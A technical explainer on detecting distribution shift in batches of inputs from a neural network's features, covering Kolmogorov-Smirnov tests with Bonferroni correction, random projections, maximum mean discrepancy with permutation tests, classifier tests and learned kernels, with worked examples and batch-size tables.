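# Testing whether a batch of inputs comes from a shifted distribution, using a neural network's features

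## Testing one input and testing a set of inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution of a machine learning model's training data. A distribution shift is a difference between that distribution and the distribution of new inputs. It can happen when a hospital replaces the scanner whose images a diagnostic model was trained on, or when someone moves a wildlife camera to a different forest. The model still returns an answer for every image, and usually nothing in the answer shows that the inputs have changed.

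Most detection methods are pointwise, meaning they score each input and flag those whose score passes a threshold. A group-level test makes one decision about a whole set of inputs, called a batch (some papers say group or window). This is useful because many shifts are small and general. For example, a new scanner may alter every image by much less than the ordinary variation between patients. A test could not detect that change from any single image, but it might from a hundred images together.

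### The hypothesis and the terms

The operator of a model holds a reference sample of n inputs known to come from the original distribution P, and receives a batch of m inputs from an unknown distribution Q. The null hypothesis is P = Q and the alternative is P ≠ Q. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, posed the problem this way for neural networks. Their batch has no labels, so the hypothesis concerns only the inputs, not whether the right answers have changed too. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, apply the same formulation to the most recent inputs in a stream, and also ask how small the batch can be and still reveal that P and Q differ.

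Pointwise detection is the case m = 1, but one value gives almost no information about the shape of Q, so the question changes. In *TSRE* (2025), a paper on pointwise detectors, the null hypothesis is that the input belongs to the original distribution, and the detector rejects this hypothesis if the input falls in a certain region. In effect, a pointwise detector divides the input space into regions where inputs from P are common and regions where they are rare.

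A statistical test reduces the data to one number, the test statistic, which tends to be larger when P and Q differ. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if P = Q. The operator fixes a level alpha in advance, often 0.05, and reports a shift when the p-value is at most alpha. If the test is valid, alpha caps the false alarm rate, the probability of reporting a shift when there is none. Power is the probability of reporting a shift when there is one. It grows with the size of the shift and the sizes of the two samples, and it falls when the operator chooses a stricter alpha. If the operator reports no shift, P and Q may be equal, or the batch may have been too small to detect the difference.

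A two-sample test compares a batch with a reference sample. A goodness-of-fit test needs no reference sample because it compares the batch with a fully specified distribution. Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs, so researchers usually use a generative model in its place. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a batch could have come from such a model. The null hypothesis then concerns the model's distribution rather than P, and if the model fits P imperfectly, the null hypothesis is false even when the batch comes from P.

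Both kinds of test can use raw inputs or features, which are the numbers a network computes from an input at an inner layer or at its output. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 raw values, and a classifier with ten classes reduces these to ten outputs.

Much of the literature reports the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unshifted one. A case can be a single input or a whole batch. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation, while a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank unshifted cases above shifted ones.

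### Two ways for a group to be odd

*Group Anomaly Detection using Flexible Genre Models* (Xiong, Póczos and Schneider, 2011) distinguishes two kinds of unusual group. In a point-based anomaly, each member is anomalous, while in a distribution-based anomaly, the members look normal individually but their pattern is unusual. For example, the phrases "machine learning" and "gummy bears" are each ordinary, but an article that contains both might be unusual. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (Chalapathy and Chawla, 2019) gives an example from card fraud, where one $75 charge at a shop is unremarkable but a run of them is suspicious.

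Jiang, Sun and Yu (2022), in *Revisiting Flow Generative Models for Group-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, conclude from this distinction that only group-level methods can detect a distribution-based anomaly. Their example uses two Gaussian distributions in the plane. Both are centred at zero with the same variance along each axis, but the correlation between the coordinates is 0.5 in the original distribution and −0.5 in the shifted one. A generative model's likelihood for single points separated the two with an AUROC of 0.57. Their own test, which compares distributions, reached 0.67 on batches of 10, 0.77 on batches of 20 and 0.97 on batches of 100. The exact density of the original distribution also gives 0.57 on single points, so model error does not explain the low score.

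Earlier experiments support this. Muandet and Schölkopf (2013), in *One-Class Support Measure Machines for Group Anomaly Detection*, rotated the covariance of a few groups by 60 degrees. A standard one-class support vector machine found only groups that lay far from the rest, while their group-level version also found groups with an unusual shape. Xiong and colleagues made anomalous pictures by stitching together scenes from different categories, such as half mountain and half city street, and treated each picture as a group of 100 small patches. Every patch in a stitched picture was normal, and a detector that averaged patch scores could not find these pictures.

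A summary of a group can also hide anomalous points that a pointwise detector would have flagged. In a synthetic test, Xiong and colleagues placed a group of anomalous points midway between three normal clusters. Two methods that examined only the proportions of points in each cluster missed the group because they assigned about a third of its points to each cluster, which was one of the normal mixes.

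Xiong and colleagues allow normal groups to differ from one another. In their synthetic data, some normal groups divide evenly among the clusters and others have 84% of their points in one cluster. A shift test of P = Q instead assumes that every unshifted batch follows the same P. A batch that consists mostly of one ordinary kind of input breaks that assumption, and the test may well report a shift.

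### Two worked examples

Suppose that each input is reduced to one number, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), under P, and N(0.3, 1) under Q. If we draw one value from each, the Q value minus the P value has mean 0.3 and standard deviation √2, so the Q value is larger with probability Φ(0.3/√2) ≈ 0.58, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is the AUROC for single inputs. No other score computed from one value at a time can raise it, because the ratio of Q's density to P's increases with the value, so ranking inputs by the value is already optimal.

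Averaging the inputs in batches of 100 leaves the means of P and Q 0.3 apart but reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, which raises the AUROC to Φ(0.3/(0.1 × √2)) = 0.98. With batches of 10 it is 0.75. Rejection rates, which are closer to how a test is used in practice, also improve. A one-sided test at alpha = 0.05 has a false alarm rate of 5%, and it detects the shift 9% of the time from one input and 91% of the time from a batch of 100.

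In the other example, a batch reveals the shift even though each input looks ordinary on its own. Let Q be N(0, 0.25), with the same centre as P and half the standard deviation. A pointwise detector that flags values more than 1.96 from the centre flags 5% of inputs from P and fewer than one in ten thousand from Q. If distance from the centre is the score, the AUROC is 0.30, so the detector tends to rank inputs from Q as more normal than inputs from P. A small batch is enough to detect the shift because values from Q vary less than values from P. At alpha = 0.05, a test for reduced variance detects the shift in 89% of batches of 10 and in more than 99% of batches of 20.

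This is a simplified, one-dimensional version of something that happens with images. Nalisnick and colleagues describe a normal distribution in d dimensions, whose density is highest at the centre although nearly all samples lie about √d away from it. If the centre is an all-grey image, that image has the highest density, but the distribution almost never produces it. They conjecture that a similar effect explains why Glow, a generative model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, assigns higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers. Their test therefore rejects a batch if its average likelihood is either too high or too low.

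How well a statistic works depends on the shift. The batch mean can detect the shift in mean from 0 to 0.3 but not the narrower distribution, which has the same mean. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect any difference in distribution, given large enough samples and, for MMD, a suitable kernel. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution functions, and MMD compares average similarities between points.

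How much a batch improves detection over a single input also depends on how far apart P and Q are. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) takes one class of a data set as P and each other class in turn as Q. On small images of handwritten digits, a typicality test at alpha = 0.05 rejected 62% of single shifted inputs and 94% of batches of 10. On five tabular data sets, the same test rejected 12% of single inputs and 35% of batches.

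One could also run a pointwise detector on every member of a batch and compare the scores as a group. Bar-Shalom and colleagues argue that pointwise methods used this way often miss changes in the population. Their experiments include two such baselines, both simple confidence scores from the classifier's output. The strongest pointwise detectors were too computationally demanding to run at that scale, so the experiments don't show how well they would have done.

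### What a group test gives up

Testing a batch for shift does not show which of its inputs are out of distribution, and Rabanser and colleagues state that their framework cannot decide this for any given input. As a partial remedy, they train a second classifier to tell reference inputs from batch inputs, and show the user the inputs it most confidently assigns to the batch. They also looked for inputs whose removal would greatly raise the p-value, but called the results "unremarkable".

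The test also needs several inputs from the same source, which take time to collect. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, studied shift detectors for drones, with windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. At one image a second, the largest window takes over a minute to fill. They leave this delay out of their timings because it depends on the application, but for a drone in flight it may well be longer than the computation. If the source changes while the batch is filling, the batch mixes inputs from P and Q, and the shift looks smaller than it is.

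Isolated outliers are a worse problem. Suppose that 995 inputs in a batch of 1,000 come from P and five are outliers. However extreme the five are, they move the batch's cumulative distribution function by at most 0.005 at any point. Even without a shift, about one batch in twenty of this size has a cumulative distribution function that differs from P's by 0.043 or more at some point, so a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is very unlikely to detect the outliers. A pointwise detector could catch all five. The smallest share of altered inputs in the experiments of Rabanser and colleagues is 10%, twenty times the share in this example. An operator worried about occasional corrupt or hostile inputs needs a pointwise detector, whatever other tests are running.

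### AUROC over batches or rejection rate at a fixed alpha

Papers on group-level tests report either the AUROC or how often the test rejects. Jiang and colleagues divide the test data into batches of 5 or 10, score each batch and compute the AUROC. Rabanser and colleagues fix alpha at 0.05 and count how often the test rejects, including a case with no shift to check for false alarms. Nalisnick and colleagues also report the share of batches that each test rejects, with a separate column for unshifted data.

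AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing scores but also means it cannot show whether false alarms are under control. For example, a test that returns a p-value of 0.01 for every unshifted batch and 0.001 for every shifted one has an AUROC of 1, but at alpha = 0.05 it raises an alarm on every batch, shifted or not.

Something similar happened to MMD in the tabular experiments of Bhumika K and colleagues. They drew the reference sample from a trained generative model, then measured how often MMD rejected at alpha = 0.05 for three kinds of batch.

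| Inputs in batch | Batches from the generative model (no shift) | Batches of real, unshifted data | Batches of shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 0.071 | 0.681 |
| 100 | 0.051 | 0.166 | 0.979 |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.807 | 1.00 |

At 1,000 inputs, the test rejects four in five batches of ordinary data, because a batch that large lets it detect the small misfit between the generative model and real data. Larger batches are therefore not always better, even though the results in the last column improve with batch size. The test is working correctly, as the steady rates near 0.05 in the second column confirm, but its null hypothesis is not the one the operator cares about.

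The two measures can't be converted into each other, so some comparisons between pointwise and group-level methods are less exact than they appear. Almansour and Tonguz found that detecting shifts from windows of images generally worked better than detecting them from single images. For single images they report AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77 on one of their shifts, but for windows they report the share of shifted windows in which the test found a significant change. That share leaves out unshifted windows, so a detector that raised an alarm on every window would score 100%.

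## How a two-sample test is run on a network's features

The operator passes the reference sample of n inputs and the batch of m inputs through the same network, with its weights frozen, and records K numbers for each input. This produces an n × K table and an m × K table, which the test compares without using the inputs again. Before running the test, the operator has to choose which layer the numbers come from, which test to use, how to combine the results if there are several, and where to set the threshold.

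The reference inputs should come from outside the network's training set. A network is often more confident on its training data than on new data from the same distribution, so a test against training inputs could detect a difference even when the distribution hasn't shifted. Rabanser and colleagues fit their networks on training data and then compare the batch with a separate validation set.

"Failing Loudly" (Rabanser et al., 2019) compared several sources of features. For colour images, these included 32 principal components, 32 random combinations of the pixels, and the 32-number code of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and restore it. The paper also tested the code of the same network with random, untrained weights, and the ten softmax outputs of a classifier, which are the probabilities it assigns to the classes. Another version used only the predicted class.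 Because classes have no order, it compared the samples with Pearson's chi-squared test. For each class in each sample, this test squares the difference between the observed count and the count expected if both samples had the same class proportions, then divides by the expected count. The test statistic is the sum of these values over all classes and both samples.

If the features of P and Q follow different distributions, then P and Q differ. The reverse does not hold, because a network can map different inputs to the same features. A test on features may therefore miss a shift that the chosen layer discards.

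### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of a single variable, so take one feature, which is one column of each table. The empirical distribution function of a sample gives, for any x, the share of its values that are at most x:

F(x) = (number of reference values ≤ x) / n

G(x) = (number of batch values ≤ x) / m

Both functions climb from 0 to 1, with a step at each observed value. The KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between them:

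D = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

The statistic is 1 when every value in one sample lies below every value in the other. The gap between the samples' cumulative distributions can change only at an observed value, so a program sorts the pooled values and checks the gap at each one. *A Shortcut to Statistically Steady-State Turbulence with Flow Matching* (2026), which scores simulations with this statistic, reports that the computation takes on the order of (n + m) log(n + m) operations for samples of size n and m. The statistic also doesn't require choosing a kernel or any other setting.

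Suppose a feature takes the values 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.6 in the reference sample and 1.3, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2 and 2.6 in the batch. Going through the ten values in order gives the following.

| Value | Sample | F | G | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | reference | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | reference | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | reference | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1.1 | reference | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1.3 | batch | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
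| 1.6 | reference | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.7 | batch | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1.9 | batch | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.2 | batch | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2.6 | batch | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The statistic is D = 0.8. It depends only on the order in which reference and batch values appear, so doubling every value, or applying any other increasing function, leaves it unchanged. The p-value is calculated assuming P = Q. If the variable is also continuous, the ten values are independent draws from one distribution and no two are equal, so all 252 ways of assigning the label "reference" to five of the ten positions are equally likely. This is true whatever the shape of P, so the same thresholds work for any continuous feature of any network.

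The gap is 0.8 or more in 20 of the 252 orderings, so the p-value is 20/252 = 0.079, and the operator does not report a shift at alpha = 0.05. The gap is 1 in only two orderings, those in which one sample lies entirely below the other, and their p-value is 0.008. With five values in each sample, the operator therefore reports a shift only when the samples are completely separated, and the actual false alarm rate is 0.8% instead of 5%.

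The same counting works for larger samples. Viehmann (2021), in *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values for the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*, draws each ordering as a path on a grid, with a step right for each value from one sample and a step up for each value from the other. D is the furthest the path gets from the diagonal, and a short recursion finds the proportion of paths that get at least as far from it as the observed one.

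For large samples there is a formula. As n and m grow, the probability under the null hypothesis that √(nm/(n + m)) × D reaches x approaches the sum of an infinite series whose leading term is 2 exp(−2x²). The other terms hardly matter at the usual levels. Where the leading term equals 0.05, Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, calculate that the whole series comes to 0.04999922. Setting the leading term equal to alpha and solving for D gives the rule to report a shift if

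D > √(−½ ln(alpha/2)) × √((n + m)/(nm))

At alpha = 0.05 the first factor is 1.358. For the two samples of five, the threshold is 0.859. The observed 0.8 is below it, which agrees with the exact count. With 100 values in each sample, the threshold drops to 0.192. If the reference sample grows to 10,000 while the batch stays at 100, the threshold drops to 0.136. A still larger reference sample would barely lower it, because the threshold approaches 1.358/√m as the reference sample grows. This limit is the threshold for the goodness-of-fit version of the test.

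The formula 2 exp(−2x²) only approximates the p-value, and J. L. Hodges warned in the 1950s that it was "highly inaccurate" for samples of between 12 and 18 values. Wei and Dudley found that it is never below the true p-value when the two samples are equal in size and have at least 458 values each. For equal samples of 4 to 457 values, it can be too low by at most about 8%. For unequal samples of up to 200 values, they found it too low only when both samples had three values or fewer. When the sizes were unequal and between 101 and 200, it was at least 5% too high. These errors mostly don't matter in practice, because SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, tries to compute an exact p-value when both samples have fewer than 10,000 values.

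Tied values are a bigger problem with neural networks because many layers apply a rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature may be exactly zero for most inputs. With ties, the null distribution of D generally depends on the data, as *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects* (2026) points out for randomised experiments. That paper ranks the pooled values, breaks ties at random, and applies the test to the ranks. D computed from the ranks is never smaller than D computed from the raw values, so the standard threshold remains valid for tied data, but it can be far too strict. Suppose that a feature is zero for 90% of inputs from P. Between two samples of 100 from P, the gap at zero has a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the threshold of 0.192 is more than four times as large. The test will almost never raise a false alarm on this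 feature, but it will also miss shifts that a better threshold would catch. A permutation test, explained below with MMD, provides a better threshold.

### One test per feature

The KS test does not extend easily to several features. With one feature, it compares the fraction of each sample at or below a value x. With two, one can count the points below and to the left of a given point, or below and to the right, and the largest gap between the samples depends on that choice. A version that does not depend on it has to check 2^d − 1 ways of counting for d features, or more than four billion when d is 32.

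The simplest method is to run one KS test on each feature. If an operator ran 32 tests at alpha = 0.05 and reported a shift whenever any of them rejected, the chance of a false alarm with independent features would be 1 − 0.95³² = 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides alpha by the number of tests, K, so the operator reports a shift only if the smallest p-value is below alpha/K. The probability of at least one false rejection is at most the sum of the tests' separate probabilities, which is K × alpha/K = alpha. This holds however the features depend on one another. Rabanser and colleagues chose the correction for that reason, since less conservative rules usually require assumptions about the dependence.

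The correction raises the KS threshold slowly as features are added, because the threshold depends on K only through a logarithm. With 100 inputs in each sample, D must exceed 0.192 for one feature, 0.245 for 10 features, 0.267 for 32 and 0.336 for 2,048. The correction is most conservative when features overlap. If all 32 features are copies of one feature, the 32 tests give the same answer and the false alarm rate is 0.16% instead of 5%. Softmax outputs always overlap to some degree, because they add up to one.

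A more basic limitation of separate tests is that they don't compare how the features vary together. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with two normal distributions in the plane. In both, each coordinate follows N(0, 1), but the coordinates are independent in one distribution and have a correlation of 0.8 in the other. KS tests on the individual coordinates therefore can't tell the distributions apart, however many inputs are used.

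### Random directions

The two distributions do differ along the diagonal direction (1, −1)/√2. To project a point onto this direction, we subtract its second coordinate from its first and divide by √2. After this projection, the independent distribution still has variance 1, but the correlated one has variance 0.2. Along a direction at angle θ to the horizontal axis, the correlated distribution has variance 1 + 0.8 sin 2θ. This equals 1 only on the two axes, so the distributions will almost surely differ along a direction drawn at random. The KS test applies again because each projected point is a single number.

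This is an instance of a general theorem. Cramér and Wold proved in 1936 that two distributions are equal if their projections agree along every direction. Cuesta-Albertos, Fraiman and Ransford proved a much stronger version in *A Sharp Form of the Cramér–Wold Theorem* (2007). Let X and Y be random vectors in d dimensions, and let m_k be the expected value of ‖X‖^k, the k-th power of the length of X. Suppose that every m_k is finite and that

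m_1^(−1) + m_2^(−1/2) + m_3^(−1/3) + … = ∞

If X and Y have the same projected distribution along a set of directions with positive volume, then X and Y have the same distribution. So when X and Y have different distributions, the directions along which their projected distributions match have zero volume, and their projections onto a single random direction have different distributions with probability 1.

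The requirement on the sum, known as Carleman's condition, limits how heavy the tails of X can be. Normal distributions satisfy it. A lognormal variable, whose logarithm is normal, does not, because m_k = exp(k²/2) and the terms of the sum shrink like exp(−k/2). Most image features satisfy this condition because pixel values lie in a fixed range, so a network built from continuous operations produces bounded features, and every bounded variable satisfies it. Cholaquidis and Hernández-Banadik (2026), in *Weak convergence from projections along a positive-measure set of directions*, weaken the requirement further by imposing their moment conditions on the projections themselves.

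For particular families of distributions, a few fixed directions are enough to tell two distributions apart. *A Cramér-Wold theorem for elliptical distributions* (2022) shows that an elliptical distribution in the plane, such as a normal, is determined by its projections on any three distinct lines. The two distributions in Jiang and colleagues' example have the same projections on both axes, so their projections must differ on every other line.

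These results concern exact distributions, and a sample might be too small to show the difference that the theorem guarantees. In the example, the two distribution functions differ by at most 0.185 along (1, −1)/√2, and by at most 0.029 along a direction 10 degrees from an axis. With 1,000 inputs in each sample, the KS threshold is 0.061, so a test along the diagonal would nearly always detect the difference and a test along the other direction would usually miss it. A test that draws only one direction at random can therefore miss a difference that the same samples are large enough to detect along another.

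Jiang and colleagues draw several directions uniformly at random, compute the KS statistic along each, and average the results. They found that averaging gave slightly better and steadier results than a single direction, and that the benefit soon levelled off as they added more directions. The average does not follow the null distribution of a single KS statistic, since all the projections come from the same inputs. To fix the false alarm rate, an operator would therefore have to set the threshold with a permutation test, or test each direction separately and apply a Bonferroni correction.

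### Maximum mean discrepancy and the permutation test

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all K features together. It uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two points are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²), which equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ sets how quickly it falls. If X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q, then

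MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

where E is the expected value. This is the average similarity within P plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity between them. All three averages are equal when P = Q, so MMD is 0. For some kernels, called characteristic, it is 0 only when P = Q, and the Gaussian kernel is one of these.

In the example with correlation 0.8, MMD picks up a difference that doesn't appear when each feature is examined separately. With γ² set to 2.77, the median squared distance between two points from the independent distribution, the average similarity is 0.41 within the independent distribution, 0.46 within the correlated one, whose points cluster along a line, and 0.42 between the two. MMD² is therefore about 0.03, and computing it doesn't require first finding a direction in which the distributions differ.

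To estimate MMD² from samples x_1, …, x_n and y_1, …, y_m, the operator replaces each expected value with an average over pairs and leaves out the pairing of a point with itself:

MMD² ≈ [sum of k(x_i, x_j) over i ≠ j] / (n(n − 1)) + [sum of k(y_i, y_j) over i ≠ j] / (m(m − 1)) − 2 [sum of k(x_i, y_j) over all i, j] / (nm)

The choice of bandwidth γ matters because a very small γ makes every point similar only to itself, and a very large one makes all points look alike. Most users apply the median rule, which sets γ to the median distance between all pairs of points in the pooled sample. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, call the rule a heuristic because no theory explains when it is a good choice. In their simulations, it gave the best power for normal distributions with different means, but a larger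 bandwidth worked better for Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails.

The kernel's formula also varies between papers. Rabanser and colleagues give it as exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), where σ is the median distance. Unless they mean the squared distance, the similarity of a typical pair depends on the units of the features. If the median distance were 10, that similarity would be 0.00005, compared with 0.37 under the rule of Reddi and colleagues.

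Unlike the KS statistic, the MMD estimate has a null distribution that depends on P and on the kernel, so no general table of thresholds exists. A permutation test gets the threshold from the data:

1. Compute the statistic for the reference sample and the batch.
2. Pool the n + m points, shuffle them, label the first n "reference" and the rest "batch", and compute the statistic again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, for example 999.
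4. Take as the p-value the share of all 1,000 results, including the original one, that are at least as large as the original.

If P = Q, the labels carry no information, so the original labelling is as likely as any shuffled one to give the largest value of the statistic. This holds for any statistic, with or without ties, as long as the inputs are independent draws. The exact KS calculation for the samples of five was a complete permutation test because it went through all 252 labellings.

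Shuffling whole rows also accounts for dependence between features, because each row's features stay together. For each shuffle, the operator records the smallest of the K p-values from the KS tests, then compares the smallest p-value from the original data with these.

A permutation test needs more shuffles when combined with a Bonferroni correction, because the number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can be. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Testing 32 features separately at a total alpha of 0.05 requires a p-value of about 0.0016 or lower to reject on any one feature, which takes at least 639 shuffles. Testing 2,048 features takes at least 40,959.

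A simpler statistic compares only the average feature vectors of the two samples. *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the squared distance between the two averages, multiplied by nm/(n + m). The features came from frozen, pretrained networks and ranged from 10 numbers per image for simple shapes to 2,048 for photographs of the retina. They are computed once and only the labels are shuffled, so each shuffle takes little compute. The statistic is MMD with the dot product of feature vectors as its kernel, and it cannot detect the shift in correlation, because both distributions have mean zero.

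It is easy to measure how much each input contributes to the statistic. Javanbakhat and colleagues remove one image at a time and score it by how much the statistic falls. In one trial, they compared 200 images of squares with a mixed group of 160 ellipses and 40 squares. The typical ellipse raised the statistic, the typical square in the mixed group lowered it, and the p-value rose as they removed the images with the highest scores.

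### A classifier as the test

If a classifier can tell reference inputs from batch inputs better than chance, P and Q differ. Rabanser and colleagues split both samples in half, train a network on the first halves to predict which sample an input came from, and measure its accuracy on the second halves. If P = Q, each prediction has a 50% chance of being right, and a binomial test gives the p-value. With 100 held-out inputs from each sample, a two-sided test at alpha = 0.05 rejects P = Q if the classifier gets at least 115 of the 200 right, or 57.5%.

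The test needs the held-out half because a large network can memorise which sample each training input came from and score close to 100% on those inputs even when P = Q. The two held-out halves should be equal in size, because otherwise a classifier that always names the larger sample beats 50% without learning anything.

The KS test is closely related to testing with a trained classifier. With samples of equal size, the best rule of the form "reference if the value is at most x, otherwise batch", or its reverse, has accuracy (1 + D)/2 on those samples, where D is the KS statistic. In the samples of five, D is 0.8, and cutting at 1.1 classifies nine of the ten values correctly, which matches (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. A trained classifier can use rules that combine many features. Because training chooses from a much wider set of rules, the classifier has to be scored on held-out inputs.

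Accuracy discards information because it counts a highly confident prediction the same as one that barely crosses the decision boundary. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, point out that this greatly increases the statistic's variance. A variant of the test instead compares the classifier's average raw score on the two held-out halves and sets its threshold by permutation.

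### A kernel trained for power

Liu and colleagues keep MMD but learn the kernel. A Gaussian kernel measures distance the same way everywhere, so it works less well when the difference between P and Q varies from place to place. In their example, P and Q each have nine clusters in a plane, with the same centres. The clusters of P are round, while those of Q are stretched, each by a different amount or in a different direction. A Gaussian kernel would need a different shape at each cluster to show these differences clearly.

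Their kernel is

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] × q(x, y)

Here φ is a neural network that computes features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. Even if φ gives identical features to very different inputs, the term ε × q(x, y) still distinguishes them. Liu and colleagues prove that the combined kernel is characteristic.

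They train φ to make the test powerful. For two samples of size n, the power of an MMD test is approximately

Φ(√n × MMD²/σ − r/(√n × σ))

where Φ is the normal distribution function as before, σ describes how much the estimate varies when P and Q differ, and r is the rejection threshold for n times the estimate. For large n the term with √n in the numerator dominates, so the best kernel is approximately the one with the largest ratio MMD²/σ. Maximising MMD² alone would not do, because multiplying the kernel by 100 multiplies MMD² by 100 and leaves the test exactly as it was.

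The kernel is trained on one part of each sample, and a permutation test with the trained kernel is run on the rest. Without the split, the kernel would pick up accidental differences between the two samples, and a valid permutation test would have to train a new kernel after every shuffle. However, the split leaves fewer inputs for the test itself. Liu and colleagues derive a bound on the test's power that is highest when the number of training inputs grows roughly as n^¾, where n is the total number of inputs. By this bound, the best share for training shrinks as the total grows.

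With a frozen network, there is no need to split the data, because the weights were fixed before the batch arrived. Choosing the kernel bandwidth by the median rule doesn't require a split either. The rule uses both samples, but shuffling points between them leaves the pooled sample unchanged, so the bandwidth stays the same.

The classifier test is nearly a special case of this method. Let f(x) be the classifier's score, positive when it predicts "reference", and define a kernel that equals ¼ when f(x) and f(y) are both positive and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues prove that MMD with this kernel equals the distance of the classifier's accuracy from 0.5. The two methods differ in two ways. The classifier is trained to minimise prediction error, which is only a proxy for test power. It also applies a fixed decision rule to the held-out data, whereas the kernel method carries over only a representation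 and uses the held-out data to find the best comparison within it. Both differences mattered in their experiments, where average power over four problems was 0.55 for the accuracy test and 0.76 for the full method.

### What each test can detect, and what it costs

The table uses the shift in correlation from 0 to 0.8 as a common case. "Yes" means that the test will detect the shift if the samples are large enough.

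| Test | Detects the shift in correlation | Source of the threshold | Work after computing the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on each feature, with Bonferroni | No | Formula or exact count | One sort per feature |
| KS on random directions | Yes | Bonferroni, or permutation for an average | One projection and one sort per direction |
| Difference between average features | No | Permutation | One pass over the inputs, then new averages per shuffle |
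| MMD with a Gaussian kernel | Yes | Permutation | One similarity for every pair of inputs, then new sums per shuffle |
| Classifier | Yes, if it can represent the difference | Binomial test or permutation | Training, then one pass over the held-out inputs |
| MMD with a learned kernel | Yes | Permutation on held-out inputs | Training, then one similarity for every held-out pair |

MMD takes a lot of computation because it compares every pair of inputs in the combined samples. Two samples of 1,000 give a matrix of 4 million similarities, and two samples of 10,000 give 400 million, while KS tests on 32 features of the larger samples sort only 640,000 numbers. Rabanser and colleagues stopped their kernel tests at batches of 1,000 for this reason and ran the other tests up to 10,000. Averaging MMD over smaller blocks of data reduces the computation, at some loss of statistical power.

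Testing with the learned kernel also takes time quadratic in the number of inputs, but much of the computation is training on minibatches. During training, passing the inputs through the network usually takes more computation than comparing them in pairs, and a classifier test also has to pass its inputs through a network. Liu and colleagues found that the two methods had nearly the same total running time.

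## How many samples a test needs, and what dimension does to it

For the KS test, the threshold formula leads directly to a batch size. Suppose that the reference sample is so large that its empirical distribution function is practically the distribution function of P. Suppose also that the distribution functions of one feature under P and Q differ by D at the point where they are furthest apart. With K features and a Bonferroni correction, the test reports a shift when the observed gap in some feature exceeds √(−½ ln(alpha/(2K)))/√m. Setting this threshold equal to D and solving for m gives

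m = −½ ln(alpha/(2K)) / D²

The threshold is safe for small batches as well as large ones, because it rests on an inequality that holds at every sample size. *One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions* (2024) traces this inequality to Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz in 1956 and a refinement by Massart in 1990. At alpha = 0.05, the formula gives these batch sizes:

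| Features tested (K) | D = 0.2 | D = 0.1 | D = 0.05 | D = 0.2, for about 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 184 | 738 | 100 |
| 10 | 75 | 300 | 1,198 | 141 |
| 32 | 89 | 358 | 1,431 | 160 |
| 1,000 | 132 | 530 | 2,119 | 217 |
| 2,048 | 141 | 566 | 2,263 | 228 |

For a normally distributed feature, D = 0.2 corresponds to a mean shift of about half a standard deviation, and D = 0.05 to about an eighth.

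The three middle columns give slightly better than even odds of detection, because the observed gap at the point where the true gap is largest is about as likely to fall above D as below it, and a larger gap may turn up elsewhere. The last column adds a margin to raise the power. The share of the batch at or below that point has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√m), so under a normal approximation, adding 1.28 × ½ = 0.64 to the threshold's numerator before solving for m gives a power of about 90%. A guarantee for any pair of distributions requires a larger batch. With the kind of bound that *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) uses, one feature and D = 0.2 require a batch of 167.

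A small reference sample raises these numbers. The threshold depends on 1/n + 1/m, so the first entry rises from 46 to 48 with 1,000 reference inputs and to 86 with 100. With 46 or fewer reference inputs, the threshold stays above 0.2 however large the batch is.

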